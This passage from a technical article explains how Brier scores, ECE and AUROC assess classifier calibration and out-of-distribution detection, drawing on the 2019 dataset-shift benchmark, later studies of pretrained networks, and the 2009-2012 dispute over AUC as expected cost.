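| Temperature scaling | Divides the same network's logits by a constant chosen on validation data |
| Dropout | Averages many runs of one network, each with different units switched off at random |
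| Ensemble | Averages ten networks that start from different random weights |
| Variational inference | Learns a distribution for each weight and averages over networks drawn from it |
| Last-layer dropout | Applies dropout only just before the last layer |
| Last-layer variational inference | Learns distributions only for the last layer's weights |

Apart from plain softmax and temperature scaling, these methods all average the predictions of several versions of a network. If those predictions agree on familiar inputs and differ on unfamiliar ones, as hoped, the average will be appropriately less confident on the unfamiliar inputs.

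The researchers rotated the handwritten digits or moved them sideways. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each, which gave 80 altered versions of each test set. They also used 37 million records from the advertising company Criteo, where the task is to predict whether someone will click on an ad. Each record has 26 categorical features, and each feature had a fixed probability of being replaced with a random value. This roughly imitates categories that appear and disappear over time.

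### What accuracy missed

Every method became less accurate as the digits were rotated further, and the accuracies were too close to show which method was best. The Brier scores differed much more. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but by far the best Brier score on strongly rotated ones, because it was less confident overall and made fewer confident mistakes.

For example, suppose two classifiers each get 40% of rotated digits right, but one is always 95% sure of its answer and the other is always 50% sure. If we treat each classifier's confidence as the probability that its answer is correct, the Brier score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.54 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

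The next table gives each method's median Brier score over all the altered versions of three test sets. The paper's formula divides by the number of classes, which would limit the score on CIFAR-10 to at most 0.2. Some of the published CIFAR-10 values are higher than that, so they must be sums over the classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.425 | 0.733 | 0.385 |
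| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.726 | 0.391 |
| Dropout | 0.349 | 0.754 | 0.373 |
| Ensemble | 0.299 | 0.667 | 0.366 |
| Variational inference | 0.363 | not tested | 0.512 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.416 | 0.723 | 0.379 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.431 | 0.766 | 0.396 |

The ensemble had the best median on all three. However, variational inference did better on the digits, and dropout overtook the ensemble on Criteo when more than 60% of the categorical values were random. Variational inference was hard to use on larger problems. It needed careful tuning for CIFAR-10 and failed on Criteo.

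The kind and strength of corruption often affected the Brier score more than the choice of method did. On CIFAR-10, the middle half of the scores ranged from 0.165 to 0.572 for the ensemble and from 0.243 to 0.747 for plain softmax. Ovadia and colleagues conclude that the probabilities consistently get worse as the shift grows, whichever method is used.

A forecaster who ignored the input and gave every class the same probability would score 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.999 on ImageNet. The networks still did better than that on most corrupted images. On Criteo, about a quarter of the records are clicks, so always predicting that frequency would score about 0.38. At the median level of scrambling, plain softmax was no better than this constant forecast.

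Surprisingly, dropout's median Brier score on ImageNet was worse than that of plain softmax, even though the paper's summary says that dropout consistently did better than temperature scaling. Its median ECE was better, at 0.043 compared with 0.102. Dropout apparently improved the network's calibration but reduced its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, which affected the Brier score more.

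### Splitting a rise in the Brier score

A higher Brier score on altered images can mean that the classifier has become overconfident, that the images are harder, or both. Suppose a classifier is always 90% sure of its predicted class, and is right 90% of the time on ordinary images but only 60% of the time on blurred ones. We can again treat its 90% confidence as a forecast that its prediction is correct, and split the Brier score into calibration and refinement as we did for the rain forecasts.

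| Images | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Blurred | 90% | 60% | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Blurred, with confidence corrected | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Of the 0.33 on blurred images, 0.09 comes from miscalibration: it is the square of the gap between 90% confidence and 60% accuracy. The other 0.24 is refinement, which would remain even if the classifier lowered its confidence to 60%. Refinement was already 0.09 on the ordinary images, so the rise in the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.33 consists of 0.09 from miscalibration and 0.15 from the greater difficulty of the blurred images.

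"Harder" here means harder for this classifier, because the refinement term includes grouping loss. A network trained on blurred images might do better.

Ovadia and colleagues would accept lower accuracy under shift if calibration stayed about the same, because users could then see that the model had become less certain. On Criteo, however, calibration worsened, which caused most of the rise in the Brier score. Differences in calibration also largely explain how the methods ranked. The ensemble lost resolution faster than any other method but stayed better calibrated over most of the range.

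On blurred photographs, by contrast, the calibration term for ensembles was so small that the paper plots it on a much finer scale than the rest of the score, so most of the rise in the score must have come from lost resolution. Recalibrating on labeled examples of the new data could reverse much of the rise on Criteo, but reversing it on blurred photographs would require a network that recognizes them better.

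### Why temperature scaling fails under shift

In temperature scaling, developers divide the logits by the constant *T* that gives the lowest log loss on validation data. A *T* above 1 makes the classifier less confident, and a *T* below 1 more confident. With *T* = 2, the image of a seven from the first section would have logits of 3, 1.5, 1 and seven zeros, and the probability of "7" would fall from 92% to 59%. Dividing by *T* never changes the predicted class, but it can change the AUROC, as a later section shows.

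Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that temperature scaling works well when the test data come from the same distribution as the validation data. But *T* corrects only the overconfidence that appears on such data. The classifier in the example above is perfectly calibrated on ordinary images, so temperature scaling would leave it unchanged, and it would still be 30 percentage points too confident on the blurred ones.

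On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, temperature scaling lowered the median ECE from 0.127 to 0.049. In the worst-calibrated quarter of corruptions, however, the ECE was still at least 0.180, compared with 0.110 for the ensemble, which needed no calibration step.

On Criteo, temperature scaling made calibration slightly worse, although improving it is the method's only purpose. The median Brier score rose from 0.385 to 0.391 and the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. This may be because the original network was slightly underconfident on the validation data. The best *T* would then be below 1 and would make every prediction more extreme, which does more harm once the features are scrambled and the predictions are less accurate.

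More elaborate calibrators can fail in the same way. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fits calibrators for language models on some kinds of question and tests them on others. One variant was well calibrated on familiar questions, but when it was fitted on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another, its ECE and Brier score were worse than those of the model's raw token probabilities.

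### Why averaging helps

An ensemble's average prediction always has a Brier penalty at least as low as the average penalty of its members. Let $p_{mk}$ be the probability that network $m$ of $M$ gives to class $k$, let $\bar p_k$ be the average over the networks, and let $y_k$ be 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. For any image,

$$\sum_k(\bar p_k-y_k)^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_k(p_{mk}-y_k)^2-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_k(p_{mk}-\bar p_k)^2.$$

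The last term is the variance of the networks' predictions, so the ensemble's penalty is lower than its members' average penalty by exactly that variance. Suppose three of five networks give the right digit a probability of 90% and the other two give it 10%. For that digit alone, the networks' average penalty is 0.33. The ensemble's averaged probability is 58%, which has a penalty of about 0.18. The difference of about 0.15 is the variance.

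This explains why ensembles can help most on altered images, where separately trained networks are more likely to disagree. Averaging the networks achieves nothing if they all make the same confident mistake. The formula compares the ensemble only with its average member, so one especially good network could still beat the ensemble.

To check whether ensembles do well simply because they are bigger, Ovadia and colleagues trained single networks with twice as many filters. These were no better under medium or strong shift. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit, and ensembles of up to 50 added a little more. But an ensemble of ten takes ten times as much computation and storage as one network.

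Averaging the members' predictions doesn't guarantee a better ECE. *LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) reduces the resources an ensemble needs by sharing one large pretrained network among 16 members, each with its own small set of extra weights. On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, the ensemble had a better Brier score than a single network of the same kind (0.253 compared with 0.286) but a worse ECE (0.035 compared with 0.014). The ensemble was underconfident because averaging had raised accuracy more than confidence. On photographs of skin lesions, where the networks were overconfident, averaging improved both measures.

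### Inputs that have no true class

The Brier score is undefined for fully OOD inputs, such as letters shown to a digit classifier, so Ovadia and colleagues instead reported the confidence and entropy (spread) of the predicted probabilities.

Most methods had low entropy and high confidence on letters. Temperature scaling gave the highest entropy when CIFAR-10 classifiers were shown house numbers, although it had done much worse than ensembles on corrupted photographs. A method that behaves well on fully OOD images can therefore still give poor probabilities on shifted ones.

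The researchers also measured accuracy on mixtures of ID and OOD inputs, counting only predictions above a given confidence. In one test, classifiers trained to recognize ten classes of bacteria from their DNA were about 80% accurate on those classes. The researchers then added DNA from 60 unfamiliar classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right. Any prediction about an unfamiliar bacterium is wrong by definition, so this percentage depends on the share of unfamiliar bacteria in the mixture.

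We could give OOD inputs a Brier score anyway by inventing a target. The usual choice is the uniform distribution, which gives each of $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$. The penalty is then

$$\sum_k\left(p_k-\frac{1}{K}\right)^2=\sum_k p_k^2-\frac{1}{K}.$$

With ten classes, a uniform prediction scores 0 and a completely certain one scores 0.9. The prediction for the letter T from the first section, which the classifier called a seven with 94% confidence, would score 0.79.

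This number has the same form as a Brier score, but it compares the forecast with a convention about how a classifier ought to behave rather than with what happened. Much like entropy, it depends only on how widely the probabilities are spread, and a classifier that gave every input a uniform prediction would get a perfect score.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, use the uniform target to fit calibrators. They add photographs of textures to the calibration data and label each one with equal probabilities for all the classes. They also test a method by Kim and Kwon (2024) that gives OOD images a target of zero for every class. The two targets are equivalent under squared error, where the zero target adds the same $1/K$ to every penalty, but not under log loss, where it makes the loss zero whatever the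 classifier predicts. Roschewitz and colleagues use invented targets only for fitting, and they report Brier scores for images with real labels.

Uniform predictions also have a theoretical justification. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) proves that they have the best worst-case Brier score outside the training domain. In the worst case, the true class is the one that was given the lowest probability. A uniform prediction over ten classes has a penalty of 0.90 whichever class is true. Any other prediction gives some class less than 10%, and its penalty is above 0.90 if that class is the true one.

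The same paper recommends averaging the classifier's prediction with a uniform one, weighted by the probability that the input is familiar. If the letter T had a 20% chance of being familiar, the classifier's 94% for "7" would become 0.2 × 94% + 0.8 × 10%, or about 27%.

The proof assumes that one of the known classes is correct, so it applies better to a badly distorted digit than to a letter. The paper also acknowledges that a non-uniform prediction can be sensible when an OOD object, such as a pickup truck, resembles a known class. "Truck" is a reasonable guess for a CIFAR-10 classifier to make, but the uniform target would penalize that guess.

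### Large pretrained models

Developers now build many image classifiers by adapting a large network already trained on a huge collection of images. Recent studies of these networks support some of the 2019 conclusions and contradict others.

Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models for eight tasks and tested them on real changes, such as new mammography scanners and hospitals that stain tissue samples differently. Pretrained networks had better calibration and Brier scores under shift than networks trained from scratch. Ensembles were still among the most effective methods, even with only three members, and combining them with pretraining gave the best results overall.

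They also made temperature scaling more robust by adding texture photographs amounting to about a tenth of the calibration set. With this change, it performed at least as well as Kim and Kwon's method, which was designed for shifted data. This worked even for medical images, which look nothing like textures. The uniform targets push *T* upward and lower the classifier's confidence on every input, so it is not surprising that calibration on familiar images sometimes got worse. For ensembles, adding textures often made results worse, and it was better to apply ordinary temperature scaling to each network before averaging.

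In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found an exception to the rule that calibration gets worse under shift. They compared three newer ImageNet networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones. The newer networks were underconfident on ordinary images. Corruption lowered their accuracy more than their confidence, which brought the two closer together and reduced the ECE. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as the original, the ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

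The ECE can fall even when the predictions get worse. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86% on ordinary images and an ECE of 0.094, so its average confidence was probably about 77%. Suppose a corruption lowered both accuracy and average confidence to 70%. If every prediction had the average confidence, the ECE would fall to zero, but the Brier score of the predicted class would rise from 0.13 to 0.21.

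Temperature scaling removes this accidental protection. It cut ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary images from 0.094 to 0.016 by making the network more confident. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because an older network misclassifies them, the scaled version was worse calibrated than the original. For EVA, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest levels of corruption. Ovadia and colleagues saw the same kind of failure on Criteo.

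The newer networks lost their advantage when Hekler and colleagues adapted them to photographs of skin lesions. Calibration again got worse as corruption increased and accuracy fell. Hekler's group thinks the good results on ImageNet came from pretraining on very large amounts of similar data, which medical researchers usually don't have.

A study of satellite images casts some doubt on that explanation. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image networks, eight of them pretrained on satellite or aerial images. They kept each network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its output. Under simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur, the networks pretrained on satellite images became more overconfident than those pretrained on ordinary photographs, although the two groups had been equally accurate and well calibrated on clear images. The two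 studies' results may disagree because Hekler and colleagues adapted whole networks.

The satellite results strongly support the 2019 warning about testing only on familiar data. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% under medium cloud and 15% under the heaviest cloud, while nearly all the networks became overconfident. The networks' ECE ranking on clear images was almost unrelated to their ranking under medium cloud, with a rank correlation of 0.07. This figure is imprecise because there were only 16 networks, but the clear-image ranking also did not hold under noise and blur.

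Ensembles did not solve the problem here. Lehmann and colleagues averaged five simple classifiers that all used the output of the same fixed network, so a cloud that distorted this output would mislead all five. In the 2019 benchmark, methods that varied only the last layer had the same weakness, and on corrupted photographs they did little or no better than plain softmax.

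## The dispute over AUC, 2009-2012: both measures as expected cost

An AUROC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.22 have no common unit, so we can't say which is better. Between 2009 and 2012, a dispute about AUROC, which statisticians usually call AUC, led to a way of expressing both measures as the average cost of a detector's mistakes.

A detector can miss an OOD input or raise a false alarm on an ID input. The cost proportion *c* is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, *c* is 0.1. Only the ratio matters for choosing a threshold, so we can scale the costs to add up to 2. A false alarm then costs 2*c* and a miss costs 2(1 − *c*). With prevalence $\pi$, the average cost per input at a given threshold is

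$$Q = 2c(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR} + 2(1-c)\,\pi\,(1-\text{TPR}).$$

When both mistakes cost the same, *Q* is the error rate. In the original papers, the positive class has the low scores. The formulas here reverse this, so that OOD inputs are positive and score high.

### Hand's objection

A developer rarely knows *c* in advance. In *Measuring classifier performance*, Hand (2009) assumes that users will know it once they run the detector and will then choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost. To sum up the detector in one number, we can average this lowest cost over all values of *c*, giving more weight to the values we think are more likely.

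The threshold with the lowest expected cost depends on the detector. Suppose we lower the threshold slightly past a score *T*, and a share *p* of the inputs with that score are OOD. Flagging them reduces the cost by 2(1 − *c*) for each OOD input and increases it by 2*c* for each ID input, so the total stays the same when *p* equals *c*. If the OOD share rises steadily with the score, the best threshold is therefore the score at which that share is *c*.

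Let $f_O$ and $f_I$ be the densities of the OOD and ID scores, and let $m = \pi f_O + (1-\pi) f_I$ be the density of all scores together. At the cheapest threshold, $c = \pi f_O/m$. Hand weights each threshold by *m*, that is, by how common its score is. Since $cm = \pi f_O$ and $(1-c)m = (1-\pi)f_I$, the average cost is

$$\int Q\,m\,dT = 2\pi(1-\pi)\int \left[f_O\,\text{FPR} + f_I\,(1-\text{TPR})\right]dT = 4\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUROC}).$$

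The last step holds because each of the two terms integrates to the probability that a random ID input outscores a random OOD input. (Hand's own formula has a 2 in place of the 4 because his costs add up to 1.)

So a higher AUROC means a lower average cost, but the weights in that average come from the detector's own scores. For example, two hypothetical detectors might be tested on 100 OOD and 100 ID inputs and give each input either a high or a low score.

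| Detector | High scores among OOD inputs | High scores among ID inputs | AUROC | Weights on *c* implied by the AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 50% on 0.2, 50% on 0.8 |
| B | 60 | 0 | 0.80 | 70% on 0.29, 30% on 1 |

Detector A gives high scores to half of the inputs. Of these, 80% are OOD, compared with 20% of the rest. Detector B gives high scores to 60 of 200 inputs, all of them OOD, and 40 of the other 140 are also OOD. The average cost is 0.2 for both detectors, but for B nearly a third of the weight falls on a situation where misses cost nothing, so even a detector that never flagged anything would have zero cost there.

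Hand calls this incoherent. How bad a miss is compared with a false alarm depends on the problem, so it can't change when we switch to another detector. He says comparing detectors this way is like measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone.

### The H-measure

Hand's alternative fixes the weights on *c* in advance. By default he uses $6c(1-c)$, the Beta(2,2) distribution, which is highest when the two mistakes cost the same and falls to zero at the extremes. If *L* is the average lowest cost with these weights, and $L_{\max}$ is the same average for a detector whose scores carry no information, then

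$$H = 1 - \frac{L}{L_{\max}}.$$

The H-measure is 0 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one. In the example, $L_{\max}$ is 0.313, and *L* is 0.186 for detector A and 0.172 for detector B. Their H-measures are 0.41 and 0.45, so B is better under these weights, although the two detectors have equal AUROCs.

The two measures can also rank classifiers in opposite orders. Hand fitted two classifiers to a small set of bank customers, each using different information about them. The first had an H-measure of 0.038 and an AUROC of 0.567, and the second had 0.035 and 0.591. Both classifiers are close to useless, and without standard errors we can't tell which is better. This one example doesn't show that such disagreements are common.

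The AUROC and the H-measure disagree more when the ROC curve has a dent. No threshold inside the dent minimises the expected cost for any *c*, because a user could do better by choosing at random between the thresholds at the dent's two ends. The AUROC includes the thresholds inside the dent, while the H-measure ignores them. One of Hand's artificial curves has an AUROC of 0.5 but an H-measure of 0.348, which is higher than the H-measures of two other curves with AUROCs of 0.75.

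Hand admits that the choice of Beta(2,2) is partly arbitrary. He rejects equal weights for all values of *c* because extreme cost ratios would then count as much as moderate ones. He says that anyone who knows more about the costs should use a different distribution and also report the standard H-measure. For example, if misses are probably worse than false alarms, Beta(2,4) gives the most weight to the case where a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm.

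### The reply: thresholds that are not optimal

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) published the first reply, *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. They accept Hand's algebra but not his assumption that every user finds the threshold with the lowest expected cost, because users may not know how to find it and the best threshold on validation data may not be the best on new data. They also note that his objection doesn't affect AUROC as a measure of ranking.

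They imagine a user who picks an input at random and uses its score as the threshold, whatever the costs are. If all values of *c* are equally likely, the average cost is

$$2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUROC}) + \frac{\pi^2 + (1-\pi)^2}{2}.$$

With equal numbers of OOD and ID inputs, the average cost is 0.35 for an AUROC of 0.8 and 0.30 for an AUROC of 0.9. The weights on *c* are now the same for every detector, so the incoherence disappears. But this user is unrealistic, because they would flag no more inputs on average when misses are disastrous than when false alarms are. Even a perfect ranking has an average cost of 0.25 because the thresholds are random.

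A year later, the same researchers gave a more general answer in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2012). They argue that a set of scores has an expected cost only once we say how the user will turn the scores into decisions. Different rules for choosing the threshold lead to different well-known measures, including the Brier score.

### The Brier score as an average cost

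Suppose the score *s* is a stated probability that the input is OOD, and the user sets the threshold equal to *c*. This threshold minimizes expected cost if the stated probabilities are right. The farmer who covers his hay when the chance of rain is above 70% follows this rule. Covering it on a dry day wastes $70, and leaving it uncovered on a rainy day costs him $30 more than covering it would have, so his *c* is 0.7.

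We can work out what a single input costs on average when all values of *c* between 0 and 1 are equally likely. An ID input (outcome 0) causes a false alarm whenever *c* is below its score, and the false alarm costs 2*c*. Its average cost is

$$\int_0^s 2c\,dc = s^2.$$

An OOD input (outcome 1) goes undetected whenever *c* is above its score, and the miss costs 2(1 − *c*). Its average cost is

$$\int_s^1 2(1-c)\,dc = (1-s)^2.$$

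These are the Brier penalties for the two outcomes, so their average over all inputs is the Brier score. For example, an ID input with a score of 0.3 causes false alarms for users whose *c* is below 0.3, and its average penalty over all users is 0.09.

The derivation doesn't require the stated probabilities to be right. If they are wrong, users who trust them choose poor thresholds, and the Brier score includes the resulting cost. According to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, the meteorologist Allan Murphy had already found in 1966 a similar relation between the score and expected utility.

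### AUROC as an average cost

Now suppose the user ignores the size of the scores and chooses what share of inputs to flag. The user flags fewer inputs when false alarms have a higher cost. The simplest such rule flags the share $r = 1-c$ of inputs with the highest scores.

The flagged share is also $r = \pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$. Using this to replace the true-positive rate in the formula for *Q*, we get

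$$Q = 2(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR} + 2r\pi - 2r^2.$$

If all values of *c* are equally likely, so are all values of *r*. Choosing *r* at random amounts to placing the threshold at a random input. That input is OOD with probability $\pi$, in which case the average false-positive rate is 1 − AUROC. Otherwise it is ID and the average is ½. The average of *Q* is therefore

$$2(1-\pi)\left[\pi(1-\text{AUROC}) + \frac{1-\pi}{2}\right] + \pi - \frac{2}{3} = \pi(1-\pi)(1-2\,\text{AUROC}) + \frac{1}{3}.$$

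This matches the formula that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give. It is linear in AUROC, with these results:

| Prevalence of OOD inputs | AUROC 0.8 | AUROC 0.9 | AUROC 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.183 | 0.133 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.279 | 0.261 | 0.243 |
| 1% | 0.327 | 0.325 | 0.323 |

In the bottom row, where prevalence is 1%, a detector that never flags anything has an average cost of only 0.01, far less than even a perfect detector has under this rule. The rule would have a user with equal costs for both kinds of error flag half of all inputs to find the 1% that are OOD. The formula still ranks detectors by AUROC, but the rule is a poor way to choose thresholds when OOD inputs are rare.

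Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also offer a version that avoids this problem by combining *c* and the prevalence into a single number, the skew. If all values of the skew are equally likely, the average cost is ¼(1 − 2 AUROC) + ⅓ at any prevalence, as in the top row. But when OOD inputs are rare, treating all values of the skew as equally likely amounts to assuming that missing an OOD input probably has a very high cost.

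### One pair of models, three ways to choose a threshold

*A Unified View of Performance Metrics* compares a naive Bayes classifier (AUROC 0.791) with a decision tree (AUROC 0.671). The Brier score ranks them in the opposite order. The table gives their average costs when all values of *c* are equally likely.

| Threshold | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
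| Equal to *c* (Brier score) | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Chosen by share, as above | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The naive Bayes classifier ranks the examples better than the decision tree, but its probabilities are so far off that it does worse than a coin toss at a threshold of 0.5. The decision tree is therefore the better choice for someone who uses the probabilities as they are. However, the lowest cost in the table comes from using only the order of the naive Bayes classifier's scores.

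The conflict is partly due to calibration. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove that the thresholds that minimize cost give an average cost equal to the refinement term of the Brier score after the best recalibration that never reverses the order of two scores. This cost can't be higher than the average cost of choosing thresholds by share. Recalibrating the naive Bayes classifier could therefore lower its Brier score on these data to 0.188 or less, well below the decision tree's current 0.231. On new data the gain would probably be smaller, because the recalibration would have been fitted to the old data.

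Their full set of results, for equally likely values of *c*, is as follows.

| How the user chooses the threshold | Average cost |
|---|---|
| The same threshold every time | Error rate at that threshold |
| Equal to *c* | Brier score |
| The cheapest for each *c* | Refinement term after the best order-preserving recalibration |
| At random between 0 and 1 | Mean absolute error |
| By flagging a share 1 − *c* | π(1 − π)(1 − 2 AUROC) + ⅓ |
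| By flagging a random share | π(1 − π)(1 − 2 AUROC) + ½ |

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the stated probability and the outcome. With equal numbers of OOD and ID inputs, it equals the AUTC. It can't be lower than the Brier score, since squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger. Mean absolute error minus the Brier score is the reduction in expected cost a user gets by adjusting the threshold to the costs. For a user who chooses what share of inputs to flag, the reduction from adjusting that share to the costs is always ⅙, however good the detector is.

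AUROC and the Brier score coincide if we replace every score with the share of all inputs that score lower. The new scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a threshold of *c* flags a share 1 − *c* of the inputs, and the Brier score of the new scores is the AUROC formula in the table. AUROC is therefore equivalent to a Brier score that uses only the order of the inputs. This is why even a perfect ranking has a cost of 0.083 when half of the inputs are OOD. The OOD inputs get probabilities spread between 50% and 100%, although all of them should get 100%.

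### An OOD detector with a review budget

Suppose people review the inputs that a detector scores as most suspicious, and the number they can review depends on staffing. They use only the order of the scores, so AUROC suits this task better than the Brier score. Hand himself pointed out that if the share of inputs reviewed is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100%, the average true-positive rate is $\pi/2 + (1-\pi)\,\text{AUROC}$. With a prevalence $\pi$ of 1% and an AUROC of 0.80, reviewers would find 79.7% of the OOD inputs on average.

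If the budget is a single known number, however, AUROC can be badly misleading. Suppose detectors A and B both have an AUROC of 0.80, 100 of a day's 10,000 inputs are OOD, and reviewers have time to check 200. They start with the high-scoring inputs and choose at random among ties. Detector B gives high scores only to 60 OOD inputs, so the reviewers find those 60 and possibly one or two more by chance. Detector A gives high scores to 80 OOD inputs and 1,980 ID inputs, so the reviewers find only about eight OOD inputs.

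AUROC gives equal weight to every review budget, from reviewing nothing to reviewing everything, so it is suitable when the budget varies widely or is still unknown. When the budget is fixed, the true-positive rate at that budget is a better measure.

### A Brier score for the detector itself

Other systems use the detector's output as a probability, for example to decide whether an expensive second test is worthwhile. We can then calculate a Brier score for the detector, with outcome 1 for OOD inputs and 0 for ID inputs:

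$$\text{BS}_{\text{detector}} = \pi\,E_{\text{OOD}}\left[(1-s)^2\right] + (1-\pi)\,E_{\text{ID}}\left[s^2\right].$$

This differs from the Brier score of the class probabilities, which is undefined for the letter T. Because T is OOD, the detector's score of 0.06 gives a penalty of (1 − 0.06)², or 0.88. The detector's score is one minus the maximum softmax probability. It isn't designed to be a probability of being OOD, and it can also be high for an ambiguous digit.

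The detector's Brier score also depends on the prevalence. The nine images in the earlier AUROC example have an average penalty of 0.420 for the four letters and 0.061 for the five digits. Different prevalences give different weights to these two averages:

| Prevalence of letters | Brier score of the detector | Brier score of always stating the prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| 10% | 0.097 | 0.090 |
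| 1% | 0.065 | 0.010 |

The AUROC is 0.80 in every row. When letters are rare, these scores are much worse as probabilities than a constant forecast, even though the Brier score looks better.

We can adapt scores to a new prevalence. If *s* is the right probability when half of the inputs are OOD, Bayes' rule gives the probability at prevalence $\pi$:

$$s' = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)(1-s)}.$$

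At a prevalence of 1%, a score of 0.60 becomes 1.5%. The order of the scores doesn't change, so the AUROC stays at 0.80, but the Brier score falls from 0.065 to slightly below that of the constant forecast.

Kull and Flach suggest a simpler correction, which adds the same amount to every score so that the average equals the prevalence. They prove that this lowers the Brier score unless the average already equals the prevalence. In the 1% example, it lowers the Brier score only to 0.034 and makes some of the "probabilities" negative. The correction needs no labels, but the guarantee requires the exact prevalence, which developers of OOD detectors seldom know.

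### What remains in dispute

Hand replied in part that he had never ruled out other ways of choosing thresholds. In a comment that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues quote, he pointed to a passage in his 2009 paper about choosing thresholds independently of cost, and to a fuller discussion he published in 2010. He also suggested extending their result for randomly chosen shares beyond equally likely costs, which they did. They call the widespread belief that AUROC is fundamentally flawed a misreading of his papers.

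The two sides still disagree about which costs to average over. Flach and colleagues regard Beta(2,2) as no less arbitrary than equal weights, and show that the H-measure is a variant of an existing measure, the area under the cost curve. Hand thinks a measure of cost has to depend on the prevalence, because the number of mistakes of each kind does, while Flach and colleagues prefer the skew, which avoids that dependence. The 2012 results don't settle the question, since the link between the Brier score and cost also depends on treating all values of *c* as equally likely.

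They also disagree about what to hold fixed across detectors. AUROC is the average true-positive rate when all false-positive rates are equally likely, and Hand accepts that this judges every detector by the same standard. But he shows that, except in special cases, detectors can't share both a distribution of false-positive rates and a distribution of costs. He holds the distribution of costs fixed because costs are facts about the problem, whereas the user chooses the false-positive rate.

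In OOD detection, however, developers can set a false-positive rate using ID data alone. To find the threshold that minimises expected cost, they would need to know what share of the inputs at each score will be OOD, which depends on inputs they haven't seen. This is a practical reason to favour measures based on false-positive rates, though not necessarily the full AUROC, which includes false-positive rates that few users would accept, such as 60%.

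## The same networks measured both ways

A network can have a good Brier score on ID images and a poor AUROC, or the reverse. Several studies have published both numbers for the same trained networks, so we can see how often that happens.

### Two networks that agree on every digit

In the earlier AUROC example, five digits had OOD scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.45. If the score is one minus the maximum softmax probability, the classifier's confidence fell from 98% on the first digit to 55% on the last. Suppose it was right about the first four digits and wrong about the last. If we treat its confidence as the forecast probability that its answer is right, its Brier score is 0.08.

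Now suppose networks A and B give exactly the same probabilities for these digits but differ on four letters.

| Network | OOD scores of the letters | Brier score on digits | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08, 0.35, 0.50, 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.01, 0.03, 0.04, 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The Brier score can't distinguish the networks because it uses only labeled digits. B is more confident about most of the letters than about most of the digits, so its AUROC is far below 0.5.

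We could build such a network deliberately. If a separate program recognized letters and multiplied A's logits by a large number whenever it saw one, confidence on letters would rise to nearly 100% and nothing would change on digits. If it multiplied the logits by zero instead, the network would assign 10% to each class for every letter, and the AUROC would be 1. Ordinary training can also produce such differences, because the training loss depends only on the network's output for digits.

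The AUROC, by contrast, ignores class labels. If we relabeled A's outputs so that all five of its answers were wrong, its confidence in each answer would stay the same, so its AUROC would remain 0.80, but its Brier score would rise from 0.08 to 0.69.

The two numbers are still related, because confidence on ID images affects both. When a network becomes more confident about digits it classifies correctly, its Brier score improves, and the letters can more easily get higher OOD scores than the digits. We might therefore expect better classifiers to have higher AUROCs, as long as they don't become equally confident about letters.

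### Ten methods, three training runs each

In *VOLTA*, Ray and Srivastava (2026) report AUROC and the Brier score for ten methods, each trained with three random seeds. The networks classify CIFAR-10 photographs, and the OOD images come from CIFAR-100, a near-OOD set. The table gives means and standard deviations over the seeds, starting with the best Brier score.

| Method | What it does | ID Brier score | OOD AUROC |
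|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor-Sensus | Penalizes varied logits during training | 0.185 ± 0.007 | 0.823 ± 0.011 |
| SWAG | Averages ten networks sampled from around the end of training | 0.189 ± 0.006 | 0.798 ± 0.012 |
| VOLTA | Compares pretrained features with a learned prototype of each class | 0.195 ± 0.010 | 0.802 ± 0.008 |
| Temperature scaling | Divides the logits by a constant | 0.198 ± 0.007 | 0.777 ± 0.015 |
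| Dropout | Averages ten runs with random units switched off | 0.201 ± 0.008 | 0.842 ± 0.010 |
| Epistemic neural network | Averages over eight values of an extra random input | 0.202 ± 0.008 | 0.789 ± 0.014 |
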